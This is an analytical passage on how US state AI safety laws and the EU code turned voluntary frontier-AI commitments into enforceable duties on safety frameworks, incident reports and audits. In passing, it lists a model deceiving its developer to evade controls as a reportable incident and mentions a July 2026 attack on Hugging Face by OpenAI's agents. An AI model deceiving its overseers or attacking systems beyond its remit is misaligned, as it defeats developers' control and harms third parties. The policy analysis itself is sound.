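California's record is the closest substitute for negotiating drafts, and it suggests that industry consent matters even when companies have no veto. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a means of shutting a model down, and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Anthropic supported SB 53, the much narrower successor, writing to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Business groups still opposed it or asked for changes. They objected, among other things, to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error and to the lack of a 60-day period to correct mistakes.

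Lack of authority is thus the most convincing reason the fast texts created no duties, and the need for companies' agreement probably limited what the texts contained. SB 53 also suggests that binding rules can be made quickly. It became law 104 days after the expert report it set out to implement appeared on 17 June 2025.

### Which promises became law

Legislators turned three kinds of voluntary promise into duties: publishing a safety framework, reporting incidents, and letting outsiders check compliance.

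| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start | Did lawmakers cite a voluntary text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | They cited companies' frameworks but named no agreement |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Publish and follow a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 | They repeated California's wording |
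| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Give the AI Office a framework; report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | The Act refers only to "international approaches" |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish and follow a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours; commission a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | No, the act has no findings |

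California's legislature wrote in its findings that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use and publication of frameworks as best practice. It added that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, so reporting had to become mandatory. New York's findings are nearly identical. In these passages, both legislatures credit the companies and do not mention the Seoul summit.

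The state fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies they cover. The state laws' main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue. Under the AI Act, a company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

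### The framework duty and the missing pause

Under SB 53, a large developer must explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and governs the whole process. Each of these requirements has a counterpart in the Seoul commitments or in the White House list they affirm. California added a requirement to cover the risks of using a model inside the company before release.

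The law has no counterpart to the Seoul pause pledge. A developer must describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it may deploy regardless of what the review finds. SB 1047 came closer, because it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

A pause pledge can still become enforceable in California if a company puts one in its framework, because SB 53 requires the company to comply with what it has published. The company can later remove the pledge, since the law allows material changes to a framework as long as the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026. SB 53 in effect requires the public explanation that the Seoul text had asked for.

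Making companies follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vague ones. If one developer writes "we will not deploy a model that passes this test without safeguard X" and another writes "we may consider delaying deployment", and both then release such a model without the safeguard, only the first has plainly broken its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, and they note that what counts as a violation in California remains legally unclear. However, the Future of Life Institute found that frameworks became fuller as the legal deadlines approached, so the law has evidently not led companies to strip them of content.

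New York's wording is slightly more demanding, since a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York also gave its financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules, so the regulator may be able to clarify what an adequate framework contains without another vote.

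The European version is less public. Signatories of the code send their frameworks to the AI Office, which can judge them against specified criteria, a check that neither Seoul nor California provided. Mistral had published no framework for the Seoul deadline, but because it signed the code, it must send one to the AI Office, though Europeans may never read it in full.

SB 53 also settles the kind of dispute that followed the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, and the only exemption is for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A developer could not avoid the requirement by calling a release experimental if the public could use the model.

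### Incident reports and audits

Neither the G7's request for incident reports nor the White House promise on information sharing had a deadline. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. In all three states, the limit is 24 hours if there is a danger of imminent death or serious injury.

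The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. All three states list the same four kinds:

- theft of, or tampering with, model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one event
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

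The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may well not qualify. Unless it caused death, injury or a billion dollars in damage, it falls outside the first three kinds of incident. The fourth might cover it, but only if the agents deceived OpenAI itself and the episode showed a greater risk of catastrophe, and a company's lawyers could dispute both. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. This excludes many near misses, which are the cases a regulator would most want to learn from.

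Illinois's AI safety law is the third of its kind and the first to require independent audits of compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues date the governor's signature to 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July and describes the law as modelled substantially on those of California and New York.

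Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, printed before final passage, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

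Under these rules, a company can't withhold a bad report or pay more for a good one, as it could with a voluntary review. However, the rules can't make a vague framework more precise.

Audits also reversed the usual order, because legislators acted before the companies did. Wiener proposed an audit requirement in 2024, California dropped it in 2025, and Illinois enacted one in July 2026. That September, the six signatories of the White House accord promised to use external auditors, with a deadline a year before the Illinois duty begins.

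### Prototypes or substitutes

Supporters of the state laws usually present the voluntary texts as prototypes. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP (*NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*) that the act largely replicated promises from the Biden years and the Seoul summit. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* quotes a stronger version of this claim: "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of corporate commitments into something the public can monitor and enforce.

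The statutes largely support this. Three state laws and the EU code include the framework duty, and both states that wrote findings justified it by citing what companies already did. Legislators can more easily defend a duty that several large companies have shown to be workable. The RAISE Act's sponsors used the EU's rules in the same way, as the title of the New York State Senate's *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* indicates.

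Sponsors have a reason to exaggerate how closely the laws follow companies' earlier commitments, because a bill that only makes companies keep their word sounds modest. But the laws also contain duties that no company had accepted in Washington or Seoul. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers and punishes materially false statements about a company's compliance with its framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that whistleblower protections are common in the frameworks it compares but missing from the RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments.

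The Seoul text may also deserve less credit than the company policies it drew on. SB 1047 already required written safety protocols when Wiener introduced it, three months before the Seoul summit. But the summit led more companies to adopt frameworks, which made it easier for lawmakers to call the frameworks an industry practice.

The International AI Safety Report's role is easier to document. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the first edition's three categories of risk and quoted its account of the evidence dilemma. The RAISE Act's sponsors cited the report's warnings about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. These citations don't prove that the report changed any votes, but they are better evidence that it was used than a minister's foreword is.

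According to the substitute reading, voluntary promises delayed legislation by letting governments claim that they had already acted. The US federal government is one example. The Congressional Research Service lists securing voluntary industry commitments as part of the federal approach, and finds that many bills in the last two Congresses also emphasised voluntary guidelines. It notes that states passed their own rules in the absence of federal ones. Britain is another example. Labour promised a law on frontier AI at the 2024 election, but Ritchie and colleagues found in 2025 that it had not yet delivered one.

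Neither source shows that the promises caused the delay, though the timing fits. Britain had preferred light regulation since at least 2022, and Congress often fails to pass technology laws even on subjects with no voluntary agreement. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit and passed an AI law the same year. The EU took part in the G7's work on the Hiroshima Code and reached a deal on the AI Act within six weeks of the code's publication.

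Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is a useful test of whether the companies' commitments took the place of law, because he stopped a bill and gave his reasons. In the long extract that the Assembly committee reprints, he objects that the bill covered only the largest models, ignored how risky their uses were and lacked an empirical basis. He mentions guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing but does not argue that the companies' promises made a law unnecessary, and he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". A statement from a government minister or legislator citing the commitments as a reason to wait would be much better evidence that they took the place of law than the timing of events is.

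Broken voluntary commitments can also strengthen the case for a bill. Bores's opinion piece for Transformer, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, argued that companies had failed to meet their commitments and undercut one another on safety to release products faster. He used the same commitments to argue that the law was both feasible and necessary. The two arguments are compatible because a practice can be workable for a careful company and still be abandoned under competitive pressure.

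This evidence suggests that the fast agreements were more likely prototypes for binding law than substitutes for it in California and New York, where the texts can be compared line by line. It remains plausible that they were substitutes at the federal level. The state laws could also become substitutes for stronger rules if Congress adopted a weak one as the national standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues against adopting California's law nationally because the state has no systematic way to verify that companies comply.

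### Enforcement in late 2026

By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. The European Commission had gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models four months earlier. New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect.

California's attorney general has to sue to collect a penalty, so any penalty would become public. Violations are harder to discover, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. Outsiders checked the voluntary promises in similar ways, but a journalist's discovery can now lead to a lawsuit.

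Outsiders can't yet tell whether companies are reporting incidents. The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. The office's first summary is due on 1 January 2027. It will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not whose models were involved. New York's first summary is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that.

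The state laws also face a political threat. Pozza, Scott and White point out that New York's law is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace the patchwork of state rules with federal legislation. A federal statute could override all three state laws, and California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the law would give way to the extent that federal law overrode it.

California's Office of Emergency Services may also accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident-reporting rules, if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent. A company that chooses the federal standards and then fails to meet them breaks California law, so otherwise nonbinding federal guidance could become enforceable under state law. Illinois has a similar arrangement but accepts only federal standards that also require independent audits.
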